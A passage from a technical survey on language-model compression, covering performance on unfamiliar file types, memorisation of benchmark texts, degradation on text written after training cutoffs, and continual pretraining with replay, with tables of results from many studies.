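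A model that does poorly with these tokens may therefore still be able to find patterns in images. The good result with ASCII characters doesn't show that the model learned about images from text, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model can exploit this through in-context adaptation by continuing recent patterns in its input.

### Spreadsheets, code and other unfamiliar files

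*Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two compressors on office files and scanned documents: Zstd, a general-purpose compressor, and LLMZip, which uses a frozen 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The table also includes O'Neill and colleagues' results for gzip and PAQ8L on the same two files. All figures are compressed sizes as percentages of the original size, excluding the size of the model.

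| Compressor | Spreadsheet | Fax image |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 20.1% | 11.0% |
| LLMZip | 8.1% | 12.9% |
| Zstd, high setting | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| PAQ8L | 1.1% | 4.4% |

LLMZip compressed the spreadsheet much better than gzip did, so the model found some of its regularities. But PAQ8L's file was only about a seventh the size of LLMZip's. PAQ8L started with no information about the spreadsheet and learned its structure while compressing it. On such repetitive files, a compressor can learn much from the file itself, and general knowledge of language helps little.

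Armstrong and colleagues' compressor chooses a method separately for each block. It first tries a fast setting of Zstd. If the block shrinks by a factor of 1.05 to 3, the compressor sends it to a language model, and otherwise it uses Zstd at a high setting. This rule sent the spreadsheet and the fax image to Zstd, which took less than half a second on each, while LLMZip took 36 hours on the spreadsheet and 17 hours on the fax image. The rule does not always pick the better method, since Zstd compressed a small program file slightly less than LLMZip did.

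Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, examined smaller changes of subject and style. They used transformers trained only on enwik8. These models read text one byte at a time, so every byte value had its own symbol. They tested the models on Python programs, mathematics problems and the works of Shakespeare. The table also includes two Llama models, which were trained on much more varied data.

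| Compressor | enwik8 | Python code | Mathematics | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 49.1% | 36.7% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 31.6% | 65.7% | 56.3% | 44.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 18.5% | 41.0% | 34.2% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.2% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.2% | 5.6% | 6.9% | 4.7% |

The smallest transformer needed twice as many bits per byte on code as on Wikipedia, although gzip compressed code better than Wikipedia. The larger transformer did better on every dataset but still compressed code less well than gzip. Both transformers did slightly better on enwik9, most of which was not in their training data, than on enwik8, so they had not simply memorised enwik8. They had learned patterns that hold throughout Wikipedia but are of limited use for compressing Python programs.

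gzip would have done better if the test had used longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues cut all the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each one separately, so gzip had to start afresh every time. On enwik8 as a whole, it reaches 36% instead of 49%. Short pieces favour pretrained models over compressors that learn from the file, and on whole files gzip's advantage on code would probably be larger.

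Training on the bytes of images or audio helps a model compress those kinds of data. In 2024, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained small transformers on raw bytes of text, images and audio, separately and in combination. At best, they compressed audio from a new dataset to 49% of its original size, even counting the model's parameters, compared with 54% for FLAC. But the models generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training and, unlike Chinchilla, could not make up for this by adapting to their input.

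### Benchmark texts in the training data

A language model may compress a famous text well because it has memorised it, as Llama's results on Shakespeare suggest. Moving from the model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion reduced the compressed size by 6% to 11% on code, mathematics and Wikipedia, but by 66% on Shakespeare. A general improvement in predicting English would not affect one author so strongly, so the larger model had probably memorised long passages.

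Armstrong and colleagues compared *Alice* with three news articles from December 2025, which Llama 3 could not have seen in training. The 8-billion-parameter version compressed the book to 0.39 bits per character and the news to 0.75. Zstd compresses both to about 2.6, so the book isn't easier to compress in general. Memorisation probably explains much of the gap. However, the three articles total less than 15 kilobytes and come from one news site, so 0.75 is only a rough indication of performance on new text.

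A text model tested on *Alice* or Wikipedia may have been trained on the same text, whereas cmix and NNCP have to learn it from scratch. Memorisation helps with archiving *Alice*, as long as the decoder has the same model, but it makes the benchmark a misleading guide to how a frozen model will do on new data.

### Adding online predictors to a frozen model

Nacrith uses SmolLM2, a frozen language model with 135 million parameters, and two parts that learn during compression. One is a table of the tokens that have followed each sequence of up to four tokens in the file. The other slightly adjusts the language model's probabilities after each token, raising those of tokens the model has underestimated.

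Tacconelli added the components one at a time and measured the results in bits per byte on *Alice* and on the first megabyte of enwik8.

| Version | *Alice* | enwik8, first megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.861 | 1.817 |
| With more precise probabilities | 1.358 | 1.300 |
| With adjusted probabilities | 1.341 | 1.285 |
| With the token table | 0.940 | 0.897 |
| Full system | 0.939 | 0.896 |

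The largest gain came from dividing the arithmetic coder's interval more finely, not from adaptation. The first version divided the interval into 65,536 units and reserved one for each of SmolLM2's 49,152 tokens to avoid zero probabilities. This left only a quarter of the interval for the model's predictions and wasted up to two bits per token. Dividing the interval into about 16.8 million units made the reserved share negligible and cut the compressed size by more than a quarter.

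The token table gave most of the remaining improvement. Tacconelli had planned for Nacrith to average the table's predictions with the language model's, using weights that depend on each predictor's total past performance. But the table's weight fell almost to zero within a few dozen tokens, as in any Bayesian mixture with one predictor that is worse overall. The improvement came instead from a separate rule that skips the language model and uses the table's predictions alone whenever their entropy is below 1.5 bits.

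This rule reduced the size by about 30% on both texts. That is surprisingly large for a table that starts empty and uses only the previous four tokens, especially since the language model can use up to 2,048. Tests on more texts would show whether the gain is typical.

Since *Alice* and Wikipedia were almost certainly in SmolLM2's training data, Tacconelli also tested a British government report on deprivation from October 2025, a year after the model's release. Nacrith compressed it to 0.72 bits per byte, FineZip with the same language model to 0.98, and cmix to 1.15. Because Nacrith and FineZip used the same model, Nacrith's advantage over FineZip comes from its other components. These include the more precise probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from the file.

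Tacconelli takes the low figure on the new report as evidence that memorisation had only a limited effect on the standard benchmarks. But the report is also easier for gzip to compress, at 2.19 bits per byte instead of 2.85 for *Alice*. Nacrith's output is 44% smaller than cmix's on *Alice* and 37% smaller on the report. Some of that difference may come from memorisation, and some from the report's greater length, which gives cmix more to learn from. Earlier editions of the report may also have been in the training data and may share much of its wording.

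### A weighted product of two predictors

Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler repair, which combines the frozen model with a single set of counts. The counts start empty and give each symbol a probability by Laplace's rule. If p is the model's probability for a symbol and q is the probability from the counts, the combined probability is

q^α p^(1−α) / Z

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and Z is the sum of q^α p^(1−α) over all possible symbols, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

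A product can give a symbol a higher probability than either predictor does. Suppose the model gives symbols A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, while the counts give them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. An ordinary average with equal weights leaves B at 0.45. With α = 1/2, the product raises B to 0.59, because B is the only symbol to which both predictors give a high probability.

The combined code length for a symbol is the weighted average of the two predictors' code lengths, plus log₂ Z. Since Z is never greater than 1, the last term never lengthens the code. In the example, Z is 0.77, so the combination needs 0.38 bits less than the weighted average, whichever symbol occurs. The saving is larger when the predictors disagree more.

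Zhang and colleagues prove that the best value of α makes the combination at least as good as the better of the two predictions. This follows because α = 0 gives the model alone and α = 1 gives the counts alone. But a user has to estimate α, and the guarantee doesn't cover a poor estimate. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from a single 2,048-byte piece of the new data. For the smallest transformer on Python code, this gave an average compressed size of 54.4%, close to the 53.9% they found by searching the full range of α in small steps.

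The combination is a considerable improvement, since the transformer alone needs 65.7% and the counts alone 64.7%. The counts ignore the order of the symbols, but they soon reflect that a Python program uses more brackets and underscores than a Wikipedia article. For the transformer with 3.2 million parameters, the combination reduced the size from 41.0% to 36.6%, about the same as gzip. Adding counts helps little when the model already predicts the data well. It made almost no difference on Wikipedia, and on code it improved Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters only from 5.61% to 5.57%.

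Fitting one number is also less likely to overfit than retraining the whole model on so little data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest transformer on one piece of code, and it scored 61.8% on the whole set, worse than the weighted product's 56.4% in the same test (lower is better). For the transformer with 3.2 million parameters, fine-tuning did better than the weighted product, at 35.5% compared with 37.2%.

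The counts adapt to each piece of data, but α stays fixed after the initial fit. If a file began with Wikipedia articles and continued with Python code, a weight α fitted to the articles would give the counts almost no influence when the compressor reached the code. Fixed Share could address this by treating several values of α as experts and moving between them.

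## Language models tested on text from later years

A frozen language model used after its training cutoff has to predict text written after that date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measures how much web text changes from year to year and how much worse a model predicts text from a year it was not trained on. The paper studies three large collections of training text, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, all from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The collections begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025.

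Over these years, the typical document became longer, and Zstd compressed the text slightly better. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. Thomas and colleagues also used neural networks to represent each document's meaning as a list of numbers. By this measure, the change within one collection was about as large as the difference between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013.

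Some of the change comes from how Common Crawl gathers pages. In 2017 it began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites, and the number of different sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Subjects also shifted most sharply that year. AI-written text is a more recent influence. Its estimated share was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, long after the other trends began.

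### Models trained on a single year

Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, always on the same amount of text, and tested it on all the years. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Nobody can compute a model's redundancy on real web text, because its entropy is unknown. But both models' losses on text from year t include the same entropy, so it cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. The excess loss is therefore the difference between the two models' redundancies, and it isn't affected by some years being harder to predict than others.

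The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between them. It was also larger when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than the other way round. One likely reason is that people keep writing about past events. In addition, the years are those in which Common Crawl collected the pages, and *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that new crawls contain a good deal of old text. A model trained on the 2020 crawl is therefore also trained on many pages written by 2014.

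A deployed model has to predict text written after its training data, which is harder than predicting text from the same years. Developers who shuffle documents from all years before splitting them into training and test sets will therefore underestimate the model's loss in use.

### Forecasting next year's score

Benchmark scores also change with the date of the test data. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents, answering biomedical questions and rating software vulnerabilities. They tried to forecast each model's next score from its earlier ones. The table gives the average error of these forecasts in percentage points. The monthly figures exclude two datasets that lacked suitable dates.

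| Forecast | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2, a neural forecaster | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using the latest score instead of the historical mean cut the error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. Exponential smoothing, which many compressors use to update their probabilities, was clearly better than the latest score only for monthly forecasts, probably because monthly scores are based on fewer examples and are noisier.

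The model with the best historical mean can also be the wrong choice. On a test of predicting a paper's subject from its title, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had the best historical mean in all 11 target years, but Qwen3 with 32 billion performed best in ten of them. A Bayesian mixture is slow to change experts for the same reason.

Many of the test items predate the models' training cutoffs, so these results apply to the date of the data in general, not just the period after training. Thomas and colleagues ran a stricter test on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, using only months after each model's cutoff as both history and targets. The latest score still predicted the target scores with 39% lower error than the historical mean did.

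### Better scores on newer data

A fixed model can also do better on newer test data. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions based on news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the more recent articles. When asked to identify which paper a scientific passage cites, both did worse on the more recent passages.

Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 classified Reddit posts with pictures as true or fake, and their accuracy also rose substantially from the 2012 posts to the 2019 posts. All the posts predate the models' August 2024 training cutoff by several years, so the cutoff can't explain the trend. Perhaps the fake posts became easier to recognise, or the training data contained more about the later years.

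A rise or fall in a model's score therefore doesn't prove whether the model is up to date. A second model trained on newer data is a better reference, because both models are scored on the same test.

### An older and a newer model on the same text

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, made this comparison with transformers of 287 million parameters. The older model learned from text up to September 2017. The newer one learned from the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. The test used 24,000 other documents from those years. The paper reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word, and the table converts the results to bits.

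| Test text | Newer model (bits per word) | Older model (bits per word) | Increase in perplexity | Newer model's training text from the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 4.40 | 4.49 | 6% | 6% |
| News (larger collection) | 4.20 | 4.41 | 16% | 35% |
| Scientific abstracts | 4.42 | 4.53 | 8% | 15% |

The largest increase in perplexity, 16%, corresponds to only about 5% more bits. The older model was furthest behind where the newer one had the most recent text to learn from, so the figures don't show that one kind of text changes faster than another. The gap grew over the two test years, and also when Lazaridou and colleagues moved the training period back in six-month steps, as far as 2012. They found the same pattern for five earlier test periods and for German news.

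The older model fell behind fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were common in the test news but rare or absent in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The older model needed 6.8 bits on average for these words, compared with 4.5 for all words.

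In-context adaptation made up for part of this. The older model needed 9.4 bits to encode one of the new words the first time it appeared in a document. The second time, it needed 6.2 bits if the first occurrence was still in its memory and 11.4 bits if it wasn't. The 11.4-bit figure comes only from long documents, so the comparison is rough, but a transformer can evidently copy a word it has just read even if the word was rare in training.

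Giving a model the relevant text can completely remove the disadvantage of older training data. When they could read the article, models trained on news up to 2008 answered questions about 2009 news as well as models trained on news up to 2009. Without the relevant text, models' accuracy on questions about who held government posts in 2019 dropped sharply as their training data got older.

A larger model, with 448 million parameters, predicted better overall, but it fell behind the newer small model at the same rate as the older small model did. By late 2019 the newer small model predicted better than the larger, older one.

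### Eighty-three months of compressed text

Li and colleagues used 14 open models to compress text from January 2017 to November 2023. Each month's sample contained that month's versions of the same 500 Wikipedia articles, stories from the BBC's front page, new or heavily changed files from 75 software projects, and randomly chosen research papers from the online archive arXiv. They treated text from 2023 as newer than every model's training data, although most of the developers had not published a cutoff date.

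The table shows how the compressed size changed from 2017–2022 to 2023, in percentage points of the original size. A plus sign means worse compression.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | News | Code | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.29 | −0.09 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | +0.57 | +0.46 | +0.33 | −0.08 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | +1.10 | +0.75 | +0.45 | −0.02 |
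| Llama 2, 70 billion | +0.62 | +0.71 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| gzip | −0.12 | +0.80 | −1.73 | −0.07 |

LLaMA with 65 billion parameters compressed Wikipedia articles from 2017–2022 to 3.57% of their original size and articles from 2023 to 4.67%, an increase of 1.10 percentage points, or 31%. Li and colleagues give the increase as 20% in their text, but their table doesn't support that number.

gzip has no training data to go out of date, so it provides a check on whether the text itself became harder to compress. It did slightly better on Wikipedia in 2023 and much better on code, so the models' losses there don't come from less repetitive text. News is less clear. gzip's output grew by 2% and that of the largest LLaMA model by 10%, so harder text may account for some of the model's loss, but probably not most of it.

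All 14 models that Li and colleagues tested compressed research papers from 2023 slightly better than older ones. Lazaridou and colleagues had found that an older model did worse than a newer one on scientific abstracts. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared new papers with old ones, while Lazaridou and colleagues compared two models on the same abstracts. A frozen model can compress new papers as well as old ones and still do worse than a model trained on recent papers.

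The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. In Lazaridou and colleagues' test, a larger model's performance worsened at the same rate as a smaller one's. In Li and colleagues' test, compression of Wikipedia worsened more than three times as much for the largest LLaMA model as for the smallest, although the largest still compressed the 2023 articles far better. Memorisation would explain the larger decline, because a larger model can remember more of an article's old wording and loses that advantage as editors rewrite the article.

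### Three causes of a rise after the cutoff

Code length can rise after the cutoff because the model had memorised pages from its training period, which shortens the code for those pages but not for new ones. It can also rise because the new text contains facts, names and words that the model could not have learned, or because researchers or web crawlers changed how they collected the data. All three can happen at once, and we can't tell from the total code length how much each contributes.

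Using the same sources in every year helps rule out changes in how the text was collected, so Li and colleagues followed the same articles, software projects and news site. The excess loss of single-year models could still come from such changes, because the model trained on the test year has also learned the new mix of sites. A compressor such as gzip can show whether the new text is more or less repetitive, but not whether it contains unfamiliar facts.

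Lazaridou and colleagues tested both models on documents that neither had trained on, which reduces the role of memorisation. The newer model could still learn from other articles about the same events, so most of the gap between the models should come from new facts and vocabulary. The loss for each type of word supports this, since the older model fell behind fastest on names and numbers.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, show why memorisation can't be measured by comparing a model's loss on old text that it probably saw in training with its loss on new text that it can't have seen. They applied five tests for detecting training data to the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and took the seen and unseen text from the same sources and period. For the largest model, the simplest test, which uses only the model's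 loss, gave a Wikipedia passage from the training data a higher score than an unseen one 51.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The other tests were also close to guessing on most kinds of text.

Duan and colleagues attribute the much better results reported in earlier studies to a difference in dates between the seen and unseen text. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached the same conclusion for Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023, where the tests had picked up changes in style and subject. In *SoK* (2024), a review of such tests, a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, found strong differences between the supposed training and non-training text in all six datasets examined.

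These results also suggest that training on a page once gives a model little advantage in predicting it. Duan and colleagues found that training text became easier to detect the more times a model trained on it. Memorisation is therefore a more plausible explanation for a model's advantage on Wikipedia articles, which are copied widely across the web, than on ordinary news stories.

### Changing the wording of a question

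Researchers can also change a test's wording while keeping its content. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of questions from dated research papers. For one kind, models filled in words missing from the abstracts. On one set of papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points lower on papers from after their cutoffs, and on a second set, three other models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. For the other kind, a language model wrote reasoning questions based on the papers' theorems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on these questions when the papers came from after their cutoffs.

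The decline on missing words fits the idea that the models remembered the abstracts' wording. But the two kinds of questions also test different abilities, and new terms in later abstracts may be harder to guess. The researchers' LiveCodeBench test is more convincing. When a language model reworded the programming problems without changing their solutions, the usual decline after the cutoff disappeared.

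### What scores alone cannot separate

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, examine memorisation in tests where a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. A model may do well on events from before its cutoff because it read the outcomes, or because it legitimately knows more about the world around that time. They prove that no number of forecasts and outcomes can separate these two explanations. Data from before the cutoff show only the model's actual error. Without memorised outcomes, its error could be anything from that value up to the maximum possible, and data from after the cutoff don't narrow the range.

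The proof assumes a loss with an upper limit. Log loss has none, so by the same argument memorisation could shorten a code by an arbitrarily large amount.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, even though testers usually take this pattern as a sign of memorisation.

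Additional information can separate the two causes. If the exact cutoff is known, a sudden change in error there suggests memorisation, because background knowledge should become less useful gradually, while memorised outcomes end at the cutoff. If it isn't known, a tester can use a second model that has not seen the outcomes and whose knowledge becomes less useful in a similar way. The difference between the two models' changes in error then estimates the effect of memorisation. The estimate is too high if the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge.

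Zhang and Stadie checked these methods by planting answers in the training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The copies had practically the same squared error on questions with no planted documents. On questions with 64 documents, the error of the copy trained on the outcomes was 0.063 lower. This is a considerable advantage, since always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25.

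At the artificial cutoff, error jumped by 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other copy. The larger jump overstated the benefit of having seen the outcomes, which averaged only 0.024 per planted question. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" and did worse on later questions. A sudden change at the cutoff can therefore include side effects of the training data as well as the effect of memorised answers.

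The evidence for commercial models was mixed. Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. The jump was 0.034, and not statistically significant, when they compared it with other companies' models. They also found no significant jump in that comparison at the cutoffs of three other leading models, although the tests could have missed small effects.

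### When a model's knowledge ends

All these methods depend on knowing when the training data end, but there may be no single date. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and looked for the month whose versions a model predicted best. Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, best predicted versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data were older versions, mostly from web crawls, and deduplication software had missed many of them.

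LLaMA's training text also comes from different years. Li and colleagues set its cutoff at 2020 because most of the text came from web crawls between 2017 and 2020, but its Wikipedia copy dates from August 2022. LLaMA's compression of Wikipedia still began to worsen soon after 2020, which makes sense if older copies dominated its training. For this test, 2021 and 2022 are therefore not clearly before or after its cutoff.

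A model's official cutoff date can also be too late. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on dated facts and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, almost a year before the declared cutoff. If a model's training data contains little about the last few months before its official cutoff, its performance will change only slightly at that date, even if it memorised many earlier pages.

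A model's choice of verb tense can also indicate when its training data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues had models continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" and recorded the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. Across 13 models without further training as assistants, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data, while estimates from Cheng and colleagues' method were off by 2.7 years. The two methods measure different things, since a model's training data can include some text from 2023 even if the model best predicts the 2019 version of Wikipedia.

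### How models represent outdated facts

Telling a model today's date only partly changes its predictions. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models asked for the year gave the new one in 94.6% of cases, but the point at which they switched from past to future verbs moved to that year in only 1.7%. In-context adaptation can thus supply a new fact without changing wording that depends on it.

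Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, examined what happens inside a model when it recalls a fact that has since changed. They asked six models 3,511 questions about who led governments, coached sports teams, chaired organisations or owned companies. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to detect facts that had changed since training. The classifier ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's uncertainty did so only 49% to 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

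A model can therefore be as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one. As with any frozen code, this confidence means that the new answer takes many bits to encode. Elbadry and colleagues report that the classifier's signal is almost unrelated to the signals for correctness and uncertainty, so it doesn't appear to make the model's answers more cautious.

They also asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The signal was stronger in the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5% of comparisons, so it depends on what the model has learned, not just on the question's wording. Since no model can know about events that happened after its training, the classifier presumably detects signs that a fact is likely to be outdated, such as how long someone had already held a post. Such signs would be less useful for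 changes that nobody could have expected.

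## Experiments in updating a language model as its data change

If a developer leaves a language model frozen after its training cutoff, it will predict new text less well each year. Recent documents placed in the model's input supply new facts, but the model loses them when the input ends. The model can also adjust some of its weights while it reads. For a lasting update, the developer can continue training on new data or train a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining from scratch as the most common way to add a large amount of new data. For a large language model, each such run may cost millions of dollars.

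### Monthly updates from 2013 to 2024

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared continued training with retraining on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They used models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 snapshot, then on the other months one at a time, with an equal number of tokens for each. In the longest runs, which used 440 billion tokens in total, each monthly update used about 2.9 billion.

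The alternative was to train seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, and always use the latest. Training them took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, and so 2.6 times as much computation as the longest continued run.

The table gives results for the larger model, converted to bits per token. Each figure is the loss minus the loss of a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024, so a negative number means better prediction than that model.

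| Training method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.118 | −0.016 | 0.209 |
| New data only, decaying schedule | 0.084 | −0.003 | 0.214 |
| Half new data, half replay | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.218 |
| Half replay, decaying schedule | −0.003 | 0.023 | 0.222 |
| Equal share from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.237 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.004 | 0.053 | 0.235 |

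Training on new data alone gave the best predictions for the current month but the worst for earlier ones, a loss that researchers call forgetting. Replay mixes old data into each update. With old data making up half of each update and a decaying schedule, the continued model nearly matched the retrained series on earlier months and beat it on current and later months.

The saving comes from reusing earlier training. By July 2024 the continued model had been trained on twice as many tokens as the last retrained model. When both had been trained on the same number, the continued model still did worse than a freshly retrained one. The retrained series was also at a disadvantage on current months, because its latest model could be almost two years old. Every method's loss was about 0.2 bits higher on later months than on the current one, so none removed the need for the next update.

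### Learning rates and penalties

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In the basic schedule, the rate rose at the start of each month and then fell along a cosine curve. The decaying schedule also lowered the peak from month to month. The best fixed peak was a thirtieth of the rate used for the first month's training. A peak ten times higher than the best made predictions worse for all periods. A lower peak reduced forgetting but slowed learning.

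Li, Armandpour and colleagues tuned these settings on only the first ten months, because a developer can't tune on future data. Halving the best peak learning rate made no difference to forgetting over those months, but reduced it by about 14% over the whole period. A short trial can therefore miss a trade-off that appears only after years of updates.

They also tested two methods that penalise change. One discourages the model from giving different outputs than it did a month earlier, and it had almost no effect. The other, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the weights that matter most for older data. It cut the loss on earlier months by about a third, much less than replay did, and made the model learn new months less well. In their implementation, both methods increased computation by about 30%.

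### How much old data to replay

If each update draws equally on every month so far, new data soon become a tiny part of the mixture. By the last update, the newest month supplies less than 1% of the tokens, or about 26 million, which explains the poor result for the current month in the table.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues also tried favouring recent months within the replayed data. They gave half the tokens to the newest month, a quarter to the ten months before it, and to each earlier group of ten half as much as to the group after it. This resembles the decaying counts in practical compressors. A simpler mixture, with 70% for the newest month and the rest divided equally among the others, usually did better.

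Replay matters more when the data change abruptly. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of models trained on English, then French, then German. The final loss of a 99-million-parameter model, averaged over the three languages, was 3.23 without replay, 2.86 with 25% replay and 2.65 with 50%. A 560-million-parameter model without replay had a loss of 2.90, so 25% replay lowered the loss slightly more than making the model over five times as large.

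A developer may no longer have the old data or the right to use it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that text generated by the model can replace it. In a small demonstration, a transformer with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in sequence, each involving three-digit numbers, and replaying its own output eliminated forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) proposes choosing which old examples to replay, on the grounds that a model forgets some much faster than others. Its scheduler is based on spaced repetition, in which a learner reviews flashcards at intervals that depend on how well they remember each one.

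### Subjects that change at different speeds

The best amount of replay also depends on the subject. The next table gives the TiC-LM results, in bits per token, for the documentation of two Python libraries. The documentation dates from about the same time as the model's latest training data.

| Training method | PyTorch | NumPy |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | −0.003 | 0.101 |
| Half new data, half replay | 0.046 | 0.055 |
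| Equal share from every month so far | 0.172 | 0.055 |
| Retraining every two years | 0.082 | 0.012 |

PyTorch, a library for machine learning, appeared in 2016 and has changed quickly. Replay spends part of each update on pages from before PyTorch existed. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, is much older, and the early snapshots contain the most about it. Models trained on new data alone got better at predicting NumPy's documentation until 2016 and then gradually got worse. The same difference appeared in questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, where replay hurt on programming and helped on mathematics.

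The best replay share, like the best window for a decaying counter, depends on how long old data stay useful, but a single share applies to every subject the model learns. Li, Armandpour and colleagues recommend a share of about half as a compromise and suggest studying adaptive shares in future work. None of their methods beat retraining on every test.

Forgetting was a smaller problem for facts in Wikipedia. Models trained without replay remained competitive even on passages that had not changed, and they often predicted a given month's edits best after training on several more years of snapshots. Later snapshots evidently repeat many of the same facts.

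### Answers gained and lost

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with web pages collected after the models' training cutoffs. They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on news with known dates. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each possible answer. It rose by an average of 0.043 for news from after the original cutoff and 0.027 for earlier news.

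Only 30–40% of the web addresses in the new data had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were repeat visits, so the new data included some replay of the old. Öncel and colleagues attribute the models' low net forgetting to this overlap. Forgetting was substantial in TiC-LM, whose snapshots also overlap, but that test measured predictions of all kinds of web text over 11 years. The news questions measured facts after one short update, and TiC-LM also found little forgetting of facts.

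Many individual answers change in ways the average doesn't show. On true-or-false questions about recent news, 25.3% of the most improved model's answers changed from wrong to right, and 13.1% changed from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained. Öncel and colleagues suggest that facts share the same weights, so storing a new one disturbs others. Some of the changes are probably guesses that flipped by chance, especially on true-or-false questions.

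The models also improved by an average of 0.028 on questions about news that appeared after the new training data ended. That data could not have contained the answers, so part of the gain on recent news may come from better background knowledge or from better question answering in general.

### Adjusting weights while reading

Dynamic evaluation is an older way to update a model, in which training continues on the text it is predicting. Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, used it to help recurrent networks exploit patterns that recur within a text. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extended the method to transformers. The model predicts a segment of text and then takes a training step on it before moving to the next:

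Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ is the weights after segment i, ℓᵢ is the loss on that segment, and η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. The model learns from each segment only after predicting it, so a decoder could repeat the updates, as NNCP's decoder does.

The best learning rate again depends on the data. Lazaridou and colleagues applied dynamic evaluation to their older model on later text, and the best rate was 20 times higher for scientific abstracts than for the WMT news. They chose each rate using three months of text and kept it fixed for a two-year test, so it could not adjust if the text began to change faster.

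Ordinary training also prepares the model badly for such updates. It minimises the loss of the starting weights W₀, although dynamic evaluation soon replaces them. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train the starting weights to do well after updating. For a text of T tokens, and with an update after every token, they minimise

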